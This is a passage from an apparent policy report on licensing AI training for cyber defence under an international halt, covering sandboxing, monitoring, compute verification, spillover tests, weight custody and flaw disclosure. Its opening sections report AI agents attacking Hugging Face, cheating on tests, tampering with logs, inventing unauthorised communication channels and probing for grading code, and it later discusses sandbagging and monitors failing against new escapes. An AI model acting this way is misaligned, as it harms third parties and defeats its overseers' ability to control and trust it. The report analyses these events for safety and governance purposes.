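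Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

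OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests two days later. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

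### Containing the licensed model

Each of the model's attempts at a task should run on its own copy of the target software, with no connection to the internet or to other attempts. The developer should preload any packages the tasks need, because a shared service can let information pass between attempts. It should also store logs where the model can't alter them, since inspectors would rely on those logs.

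The choice of tasks also affects safety. An unsolvable task gives the model an incentive to look for a solution outside the sandbox. The developer could confirm that every task has a known solution, and reward the model for honestly reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI says it is adding graders that reward models for stopping safely or identifying a broken task.

Somebody must also watch the model while it works. OpenAI uses other AI systems to monitor a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it made them better at detecting this kind of behaviour after investigating the incident, so they might do worse against a new kind of escape.

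OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much containment can slow development. After the incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI was also preparing for a stronger model, Astra, and couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, although Astra wasn't involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The company now applies its strictest isolation rules to all cyber-related work.

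The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspectorate could write both deadlines into a licence.

Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. If nearly all of the developer's 3×10^23 FLOP went into the model's attempts, monitoring could add about 6×10^22 FLOP, which is six times the amount anyone may use for training without approval. Inspectors would have to confirm that the extra computing went into monitoring, because a dishonest licensee could use it to train a second model.

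### What can instruments reveal?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions:

- Did the declared training happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false description of a run but only a 30 percent chance of finding hidden chips. The cheat will hide chips, so the chance of detection will be about 30 percent.

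Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be enough on its own to answer all four questions, so that the system still works if one layer fails.

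Inspectors can answer the first question most directly by replaying parts of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector loads one saved version, repeats the next stretch of training on a trusted computer, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this record a proof of learning.

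Inspectors can replay a random sample of the training run instead of all of it. Suppose the run has 100 stretches, and the developer secretly trains on exploits in five of them. Inspectors who replay 20 stretches at random have a 68 percent chance of choosing at least one of the five. If they replay 50, the chance rises to 97 percent. But replaying even 20 would take about 6×10^22 FLOP, and the inspectorate would need its own trusted cluster.

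The results of a rerun also won't match the original perfectly, because chips can round numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026) proposes testing how much honest runs vary and accepting differences within that range. A wide range makes cheating easier, while a narrow one leads to false accusations. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* describes them as still computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because inspectors must also reproduce the model's attempts, including its random choices and the behaviour of the software it was testing.

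Other methods record the training as it happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the AI chip. This processor could count the FLOP and take a hash of the training data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash can show that the developer used the approved data, but not whether approving that data was wise.

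*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record an AI cluster's traffic for later analysis. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence of computer use. Researchers are also trying to recognise training from the electric current that chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a published set of recordings that includes training hidden inside the ordinary running of a model.

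| Method | What it could show about the run | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and data | Whether the tasks and rewards match the certificate | Whether the chips actually ran that code |
| Replaying stretches of training | Whether the declared code and data produced these weights | Training on other chips |
| Secure processors on or beside chips | Amount of computing and fingerprints of the data | Whether the data teach dangerous skills |
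| Devices on the network | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Activity that produces similar traffic |
| Power and current sensors | Total activity, and perhaps training as opposed to use | The difference between learning to patch and learning to exploit |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret orders and undeclared changes | Whatever insiders don't know or choose to hide |

Inspectors must read the tasks and grading program to learn whether a model is learning to repair flaws or to exploit them, because no sensor can detect the difference. They must then use the other methods to confirm that the developer used those tasks and that program in the training run.

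### How much of this works today?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing if the rules were introduced today. It estimates that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. This estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. It therefore doesn't depend on everything going well, but it does depend on governments paying for the work.

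One proposed system has two parts. Data centres would install hardware that records what their chips do. Rival states would also build a data centre that all of them inspect and trust, where computers could check confidential material without revealing it. This shared data centre would suit cyber training particularly well. The developer could send in its exploits and grading program, and the inspectors would receive only the results of agreed tests, so neither government would have to show the other's officials a working attack.

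Until such equipment exists, verification would depend heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, four include verification devices built into chips, and four include devices outside them. Baker and colleagues think staff-based methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They warn that their technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

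The developer's run is also much smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues considered, which use thousands of chips for several months. They doubt that power sensors would reliably detect small-scale use of AI, because it could fall within the margin of error. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its sensors are accurate to within 2 percent, the error could equal the power used by 2,000 chips, so a run on 1,024 could go unnoticed.

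A licensed run should therefore have its own building, or at least its own separately metered hall. This would also preserve one of the simplest checks in the MIRI draft, in which inspectors allow only slow cables between chips. Training needs faster connections than ordinary use does, so slow cables make large-scale training impractical. The licensed site would need fast cables, but every other site could keep the slow ones.

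Outside inspectors also need to control their own investigation. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days after the incident, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted their report. OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident and could redact the report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. Their findings were still valuable, but a rival government wouldn't let a licensee decide which weeks inspectors examine.

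### Time to intervene

The draft lets the technical body pause a run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. It would have little time to do so. The draft's figure of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s can be scaled up to 30 times the computing on 64 times as many chips:

time on 1,024 chips = 7.3 × 30 ÷ 64 ≈ 3.4 days

The real run would probably take longer, because the draft assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed. In reinforcement learning, they often average less than that because they have to wait for software tests to finish. At half the assumed speed, the run would take nearly seven days.

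Even that is too fast for the draft's ordinary dispute process, which gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. At the draft's assumed speed, the model would be finished before the explanation arrived. The American and Chinese inspectors on site should each have the power to pause the run immediately, with a quick review to stop either country from using that power to harass the other's companies.

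Limiting the number of chips would also give inspectors more time to test the model during training. On 128 H100s, the same training would take about 27 days. If the developer saved a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) after every tenth of the run, inspectors would have 2.7 days to test each one, compared with about eight hours on 1,024 chips. The slower run would delay the finished model by 24 days, which seems minor when many reported flaws go unpatched for months.

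### Measuring spillover

Inspectors would test the checkpoints for exploit skill, but they would also need to look for spillover, the share of the gain from specialised training that also appears as general capability. Article VIII of the draft permits research on specific applications only if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. A run that taught a model to patch software and also made it much better at AI research would defeat the purpose of the halt.

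One way to calculate spillover is:

spillover = gain in general capability ÷ gain in the licensed skill

Inspectors need a common unit for the two gains, because ten points on a patching test may be much easier to achieve than ten on a mathematics test. They could convert each gain into months by checking how long past models took to improve by the same amount. If the developer's model gains the equivalent of 12 months in patching and 3 months in general capability, its spillover is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25.

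The licence should limit the gain in general capability itself, because a limit on the spillover ratio alone isn't safe. At the same ratio, a model that gained 40 months in patching would gain 10 months in general capability. The ratio is useful for comparing different ways of training for defence.

The general tests should include skills far from software repair, such as mathematics and scientific reasoning, as well as the skills needed for AI research. Ordinary programming is harder to classify because a model needs it to write good patches, but AI developers also use it to build better models. Inspectors should report the programming score separately, so that nobody can change the official spillover score by reclassifying a test.

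Inspectors must also give the old model and each checkpoint the same tools, instructions and time. Otherwise a better harness could be mistaken for spillover. The tests also need to be large. If a model solves about half of 500 tasks, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 6 percentage points between two separate sets of tasks. With 5,000 tasks, that falls to about 2 points. Using the same tasks before and after training makes the comparison more precise, if the developer hasn't trained on them.

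A model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list it among the open challenges in model evaluation. Even honest developers could face this problem, because the model might hide its abilities without being told to.

### Evidence of transfer

The OpenAI incident provides some evidence that training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on another. OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate through an approved communication tool. It found that, in rare cases, agents without that tool invented their own channels, and it believes this began as a generalisation from the cooperative training. Severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

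OpenAI also found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings during training, for example by looking for hidden files or for the code used to grade it. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the later cyber tests.

These findings concern habits rather than general ability, since a model can become more inclined to cheat without getting better at mathematics. They still matter for a licence because training a model to find flaws could also teach it to probe systems when it is supposed to be doing something else. Inspectors should therefore test how the model behaves on ordinary tasks as well as its skill.

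Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvements in the model. This doesn't show that training a model to find flaws would improve its general abilities as much. Such training seems likely to improve general programming somewhat, since both involve tracing how code behaves, but its effect on less related skills is harder to predict.

Before applying, the developer could provide better evidence with two training runs of 10^22 FLOP each, the most allowed without approval. It could train one copy of the old model on repairs and another on unrelated tasks, then compare them on the general tests. The difference would help separate the effect of security training from the effect of extra training of any kind. A run 30 times as large might behave differently, so inspectors would still have to test its checkpoints.

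### Custody of the weights

The draft requires the developer to give checkpoints to the technical body on request, including the final model. Each checkpoint is a working copy that somebody could steal, so for a cyber model it would be safer for the inspectors to test checkpoints at the licensed site. Article XIII would allow this, because it permits tests in monitored clusters as well as at the body's own facilities.

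Inspectors who arrive at the end of a licence could probably miss a copy of a model's weights, since OpenAI missed one while searching its own computers during an emergency. The company had reported by 23 July that it had locked down the weights of the research models involved in the incident. On 29 July it found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

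Record-keeping should therefore start before training. The developer could register a hash and a storage location for each checkpoint as it creates it, and keep the files encrypted. It could then split the decryption key with the inspectorate, so that opening the final model would require both of them. The inspectorate shouldn't hold the whole key, because a thief would then need to compromise only one organisation.

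### When the licence expires

The MIRI draft sets no expiry date for a special exemption and has no rule for deleting a model afterwards. A cyber licence should include both, because otherwise a developer that once had a good reason to train a dangerous model could keep it indefinitely.

Inspectors could watch the developer destroy the encryption keys, which would make every properly encrypted copy unreadable. But they couldn't prove that nobody had made an unencrypted copy earlier. Somebody might also have trained another model on the licensed model's answers, a process called distillation, and deleting the original wouldn't affect that second model. The licence should restrict training on those answers and require the developer to delete them, except for patches and the records that maintainers need.

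Deletion would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. The developer could apply for renewal instead, but shouldn't get it automatically. Inspectors should repeat the tests with the latest harnesses, because better tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. They should also check whether the model still outperforms the alternatives, since otherwise the parties would be guarding weights that no longer helped anyone.

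A renewal that allowed further training would raise another problem, because the value of a FLOP changes. If training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate the draft cites, the developer's quota would buy nine times as much after two years:

3×10^23 × 3 × 3 = 2.7×10^24 FLOP at the starting level of efficiency

| Time since the start | What 3×10^23 FLOP would then be worth at the starting efficiency | Quota with the same value as the original |
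|---|---|---|
| Start | 3×10^23 | 3×10^23 |
| 1 year | 9×10^23 | 1×10^23 |
| 2 years | 2.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

After about 13 months, the unchanged quota would be equivalent to more than the draft's ceiling of 10^24. After two years, it would be equivalent to nearly the amount of computing originally used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A halt should slow this drift, because the draft bans research into more efficient training and limits large runs to approved techniques. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Improvements in training data would be particularly hard to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that inspectors may find them difficult to define and detect. A licensee would also have a legitimate reason to keep improving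 its tasks and graders.

The technical body could measure how quickly training becomes more efficient instead of assuming a rate. Each year it could train a small reference model with the best approved methods and record how much computing the model needed to reach a fixed score. If the amount had halved, the computing quota for a renewed licence should halve too. The body would need to repeat the measurement with flaw-finding tasks, because training for one skill may improve faster than training in general.

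## Who would hold the licences, and who would receive the flaws found?

Even if inspectors confirmed that the developer had trained its model as declared, whoever held the finished model would still learn about serious flaws in other people's software before anyone else. Rival governments would want a say in who held it. They would also want to know who heard about each flaw next, because anyone who knows about a flaw can exploit it until maintainers patch it.

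### Four ways to divide control

Governments could divide control of licensed training in four main ways. The table assumes that the developer is American and the distrustful rival is China.

| Arrangement | Who could see the weights | Who could block a run | What China would still fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state licenses its own developers and notifies the others | The developer, and the US government if it demanded them | The US government | Lenient approvals and secret military use |
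| The United States and China must both approve each run | The developer, and inspectors who test checkpoints | Either government | An American seizure of the finished model |
| One jointly staffed facility does all licensed training | Staff from both countries | Either government | Seizure by the host country, or theft by staff |
| A state security agency holds the licence | The agency | The US government, and China only if the treaty gave it a veto | Use of the model for spying and attack |

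National licences would be the quickest to set up. Scher and colleagues point out that the American and Soviet missile treaties also left verification to the individual parties. But those treaties gave each side ways to check on the other, which a bare notice would not do. China would learn that the 3×10^23 FLOP run existed without being able to stop it. It might suspect American regulators of favouring American companies, and respond by approving more runs of its own. Chinese spies would also learn from the notice where to find a valuable model.

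The MIRI draft requires joint approval, which controls training better than possession of the trained model. After training, the developer would have the weights on American soil, and the US government could order it to hand them over. China's veto could no longer prevent this. Splitting the encryption key with the inspectorate would make a seizure harder but not impossible.

Each additional veto also makes approval less likely. If every government independently approved 80 percent of applications, two governments would both approve 64 percent of them, and five would all approve only 33 percent. In practice governments would bargain, and China might accept the American run only if the United States accepted a Chinese one, so licences would tend to be granted in pairs. Other parties, such as India, would have no veto and might fear that the United States and China had agreed to approve each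 other's runs and use the results against everyone else.

A jointly staffed facility would also control possession of the weights, which would stay in the building and require keys from both countries to open. Software makers would send in their code and receive flaw reports and patches. Staff from both countries would learn about each flaw at the same time, so neither government could count on using it against the other, although both could use it against a third country.

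The country hosting the facility could use its army to take it over. The developer would also have to bring in its old model, which would expose years of American work to Chinese engineers. The US government seems unlikely to accept that soon, since in June 2026 it barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. The plan would go further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets each party run its own small facility for the most dangerous chemicals.

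### A licence for a security agency

The best argument for giving the licence to a security agency is competence. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. Few AI companies can match its long experience of keeping secrets from foreign spies. VandeHei reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down.

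But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and American commentators have given China reason to worry. Uren (2026) argues in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, need access to models from every American AI company. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA has been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the US government's own code and networks. This use is defensive, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the same staff were also using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese software.

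A civilian agency such as CISA would alarm China less, but not every country has one that is independent of its intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

For the United States and China, joint approval with a split key seems the most workable of these arrangements. A joint facility would offer more assurance, but two countries that trusted each other enough to run one would have much less need for that assurance. National licences might be enough between allies. A rival would find an agency licence the hardest to accept, because of what could happen to a flaw after the model finds it.

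### From the model to the maintainers

Suppose the developer's model finds a missing length check in a program that thousands of companies use to transfer files. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer confirms the flaw and privately sends the details to the program's maintainers. They write and release a patch, usually with a public notice and an identification number. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the details even if no patch is ready.

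A licence could require licensees to disclose the flaws they find. Disclosure is the easiest sign of defensive use for people outside the laboratory to check, because maintainers know when a report arrived and whether it was accurate, and anyone can read an open-source patch. Disclosure also sets back a licensee that plans attacks, since a flaw loses most of its value as a weapon once users install the patch.

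But outsiders see only the flaws that the licensee reports. If the model found 800 flaws and the licensee reported 780, a rival would see an impressive record of defensive work. It could not know about the other 20, which would probably be the ones most useful for an attack.

Public records are also a poor guide to how much a licensee has disclosed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, reports that Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws through Project Glasswing by about the start of September, but only 462 of them had public identification numbers. A foreign government that counted those numbers would have seen about a fifth of the disclosures. Inspectors would do better to collect dated receipts from maintainers.

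A licensee that reports every flaw it finds still holds a dangerous list of those not yet patched. Of the findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by early November, about 4,460 had no recorded patch. Even without the minor ones and the duplicates, such a list would interest any intelligence service. A government that took the list could exploit the unpatched flaws even if the licensee had reported them all.

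### The American clearinghouse

An American licensee might report to its own government as well as to maintainers. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through a web platform called VINCE. VINCE refers the report to Gold Eagle and later publishes the flaw with a suggested fix.

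This could help maintainers struggling with duplicate reports. But the Department of War, which includes the NSA, is one of the departments behind Gold Eagle, and the White House announcement contains no rule on whether intelligence agencies may use a flaw before maintainers patch it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. A foreign government would have much less reason to trust it. An international licence should therefore require the licensee to report flaws to maintainers first, or at least no later than it reports them to any government.

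### How the US government decides to keep a flaw

The United States has a formal procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own operations. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. For example, the police may want to use a flaw to get into a suspect's phone, while the Treasury wants it repaired because banks use the software.

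The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* notes that the process had previously been classified, and that the National Security Council would oversee it. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
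2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to settle the matter. A board of representatives from several agencies then decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. An agency that still objects can appeal to more senior officials.
5. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reviews the decision each year.

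The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence or police work. The NSA is the board's secretariat, although it is one of the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret. The charter allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners, so some flaws may never reach the board.

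If an agency keeps a flaw secret, others may steal it and use it in attacks. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until somebody stole the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world that hadn't installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

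The number of flaws involved seems to have been small. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told an audience of hackers that the NSA was holding dozens of undisclosed flaws. Most of them had thought it was hundreds. The first official count, released in 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 financial year.

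This process covers flaws that government agencies find or acquire, so a private licensee that reported directly to maintainers would largely avoid it. If the NSA held the licence, every new flaw would go through the process, and American officials could lawfully keep the most useful ones secret. China could object to that even if it didn't suspect anyone of cheating.

### Daniel's case for changing the process

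In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations, because AI will find many more of them. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and ran the process before the charter became public. He and Healey recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

A board designed for dozens of cases a year couldn't give proper attention to hundreds or thousands. If the NSA's licensed model found 800 flaws in a year, a board that met monthly would face about 67 at each meeting. A rule of disclosing flaws by default, with a strict limit on exceptions, would be easier to run.

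AI also changes how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of a secret stock of flaws within a year. If the yearly discovery rate r stays the same, the chance that a flaw is still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. The two higher rates in this table are invented to show how better searching could shorten that time.

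| Yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

At the RAND rate, an agency could reasonably expect to keep a flaw to itself for years. If the rate were 50 percent, keeping the flaw secret would probably leave the agency's country exposed to an attack that others were about to discover. Stenberg's experience with curl, where several people running the same tools report the same bug, suggests that AI has raised the rate for flaws that common models can find.

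A halt could reverse this for the flaws that matter most here, which are those only the licensed model could find. If everyone else had only old models, such a flaw might stay secret for a long time. The licensee's government would then have a stronger reason than it has today to keep the flaw to itself, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

China has dealt with the same conflict of interests by requiring companies to report flaws to the state. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry shares these reports with the national emergency response team and a centre connected to the police.

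Two days is usually too short to write and test a patch, so officials learn about many flaws while users are still exposed. That could help them warn hospitals and power companies, but it could also give Chinese hackers flaws to exploit. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their evidence concerned who had access to the reports and did not prove that spies had used a particular one in an attack.

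China's government has shown that it expects to be told about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a tool that programs around the world use to record events. The engineer privately told the tool's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. In December China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

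The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also imposes a reporting duty from 11 September 2026, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). But that duty applies to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so officials learn of fewer flaws that nobody else knows about.

China's rule would cause two problems for an international licence. If the American developer found a flaw in a Chinese company's router and told the company, the company would have to tell the Chinese state within two days. The developer could follow its licence and still give a foreign government early knowledge of an unpatched flaw. The rule also forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese licensee that sent its findings to an international inspectorate could therefore break Chinese law, unless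 China granted an exemption.

American and Chinese practice differ in who decides and how much the public knows, but both allow the state to learn about a flaw and use it to attack. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a paper that examines this tension as AI makes flaws easier to find in both countries. The paper calls for coordinated disclosure within and between countries. A licence would be a modest start on this coordination, because it would cover only the flaws that one model finds.

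### Could a licence forbid keeping flaws?

The parties could write such a ban in a few sentences. The licensee would have to report every confirmed flaw to the responsible maintainers within, say, three days. It could not tell anyone else until a patch was ready, and its government would promise not to ask about the flaw. The ban would need an exception for officials who must protect essential services, but they should receive only advice on reducing the danger, without the details needed for an attack.

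Governments might accept this more readily than a general ban, because their agencies could go on using flaws that they found in other ways. That exception is also its main weakness, because inspectors can't tell from an exploit how its owner discovered the flaw. If they caught an agency using a flaw that the licensed model could find, the agency could say that its own staff had found it with an old model, and that might be true.

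Checks would therefore have to focus on the licensee. Inspectors could plant flaws in some of the software that the model scans and see whether the licensee reports them. The AI Cyber Challenge has already shown that organisers can plant realistic flaws in real projects. Suppose inspectors plant 50 flaws and know from their own tests that the model finds 80 percent of such flaws. An honest licensee should report about 40, but chance alone could move that figure up or down by five or six. A licensee that withheld 5 percent of its findings would report about 38, which is within that range.

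Audit logs would make the test much sharper. If the logs proved that the model had found 40 of the planted flaws, each missing report would need an explanation. With 5 percent of findings kept at random, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

A clever licensee, though, would hold back the few flaws most useful for an attack rather than a random selection, so inspectors would have to plant some flaws that are just as useful. Inspectors couldn't put them in software that people use, because a real attacker might find them. But if they planted them only in private copies, the licensee could compare each copy with the public version and recognise the test.

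Real flaws awaiting a patch would be harder to recognise. With the maintainers' permission, inspectors could keep a confidential list of flaws that other researchers had already reported, and check whether the licensee reported the same ones. The list would be worth stealing, so inspectors should keep it short and remove each flaw as soon as a patch is released.

The MIRI draft already requires access logs when the technical body's staff examine training data, and a cyber licence could also require logs of every search the finished model carries out. But the technical body would have to pass a complete log of unpatched flaws to the American and Chinese governments, and both could use those flaws in attacks.

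The licensee could avoid that by sending the inspectorate only a hash of each finding on the day the model confirms it. The hash wouldn't reveal the flaw if the licensee mixed some random data into the record first. Once the maintainers had released a patch, the licensee would hand over the full record, and inspectors would check that it produced the same hash. Inspectors would visit if many months passed without the licensee handing over the record behind a hash.

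These checks would not expose a search that the licensee never logged. Somebody could run a stolen copy of the model elsewhere, or read a finding on a screen and remember it. A government could also use a flaw to attack in the weeks between an honest report and the patch. The checks would make it hard for a licensee to keep a large store of flaws, which a rival has most reason to fear, but they would probably miss a handful.

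### The cryptography request

The closest recent parallel to a licensed exemption was in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its results in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

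Later findings were more sensitive. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but they hadn't done so.

On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out.

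The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

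In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

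On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their own statement, the companies confirm only the findings, the restricted access and the consultation with officials.

If the newspaper's account is right, the request resembled a licensed exemption. Most work on a dangerous subject would stop, but a small approved group would continue because defenders needed to know what threats to expect. The group would work under supervision and share its findings with a chosen recipient before the public.

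The differences matter just as much for a treaty. The request was informal, with no published conditions, end date or right of appeal. It concerned a subject of research, whereas a licence under a halt would cover a particular training run and count its FLOP. Only one government was involved, and it acted through an agency that both breaks and protects codes. Chinese officials had no inspectors present and no veto, and they could reasonably fear that the NSA was learning to read Chinese messages while it waited for everyone to change their encryption. This is close to the arrangement in which a security agency holds the licence, and it shows why a rival would object even if every American involved was acting in good faith.

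The findings also went to a different kind of recipient. Maintainers need the details of an ordinary software flaw so they can write a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI describe weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which no single maintainer can repair. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to move to new ones, as both companies plan to do by the middle of 2027. The companies recommend the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

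Users can make that change without seeing the attack, which is a good reason to withhold the details. But they need to know how urgent the change is, and the companies haven't named the methods affected. A licence that covered cryptography would need its own disclosure rule. The rule could require the licensee to tell the standards bodies of several parties on the same day, and set a date by which those bodies must warn the public which methods to replace.

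## What did exemptions do to earlier bans and pauses?

Governments have often exempted an activity from a ban or pause because it seemed too useful to stop. They have done this in bans and pauses covering nuclear weapons, nerve agents, whaling, a pesticide, dangerous virus research and AI. Some of these exemptions stayed very small, while one let a single country kill more than 17,000 whales. The exemptions differed in who granted them, whether they had a numerical cap, when they expired, and whether the exempt activity had a substitute.

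### Small nuclear experiments

The United States suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined after conducting two more tests in November. The moratorium was voluntary, with no treaty or inspectors. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how American scientists carried out very small nuclear experiments during the moratorium without announcing them.

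A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The core is not supposed to produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the explosive at a single point. In June 1959 two designers at the Los Alamos laboratory warned that several weapons might not meet this standard. The doubts extended to four types that had entered service the year before. Los Alamos saw no way to redesign them without nuclear tests, which the moratorium banned.

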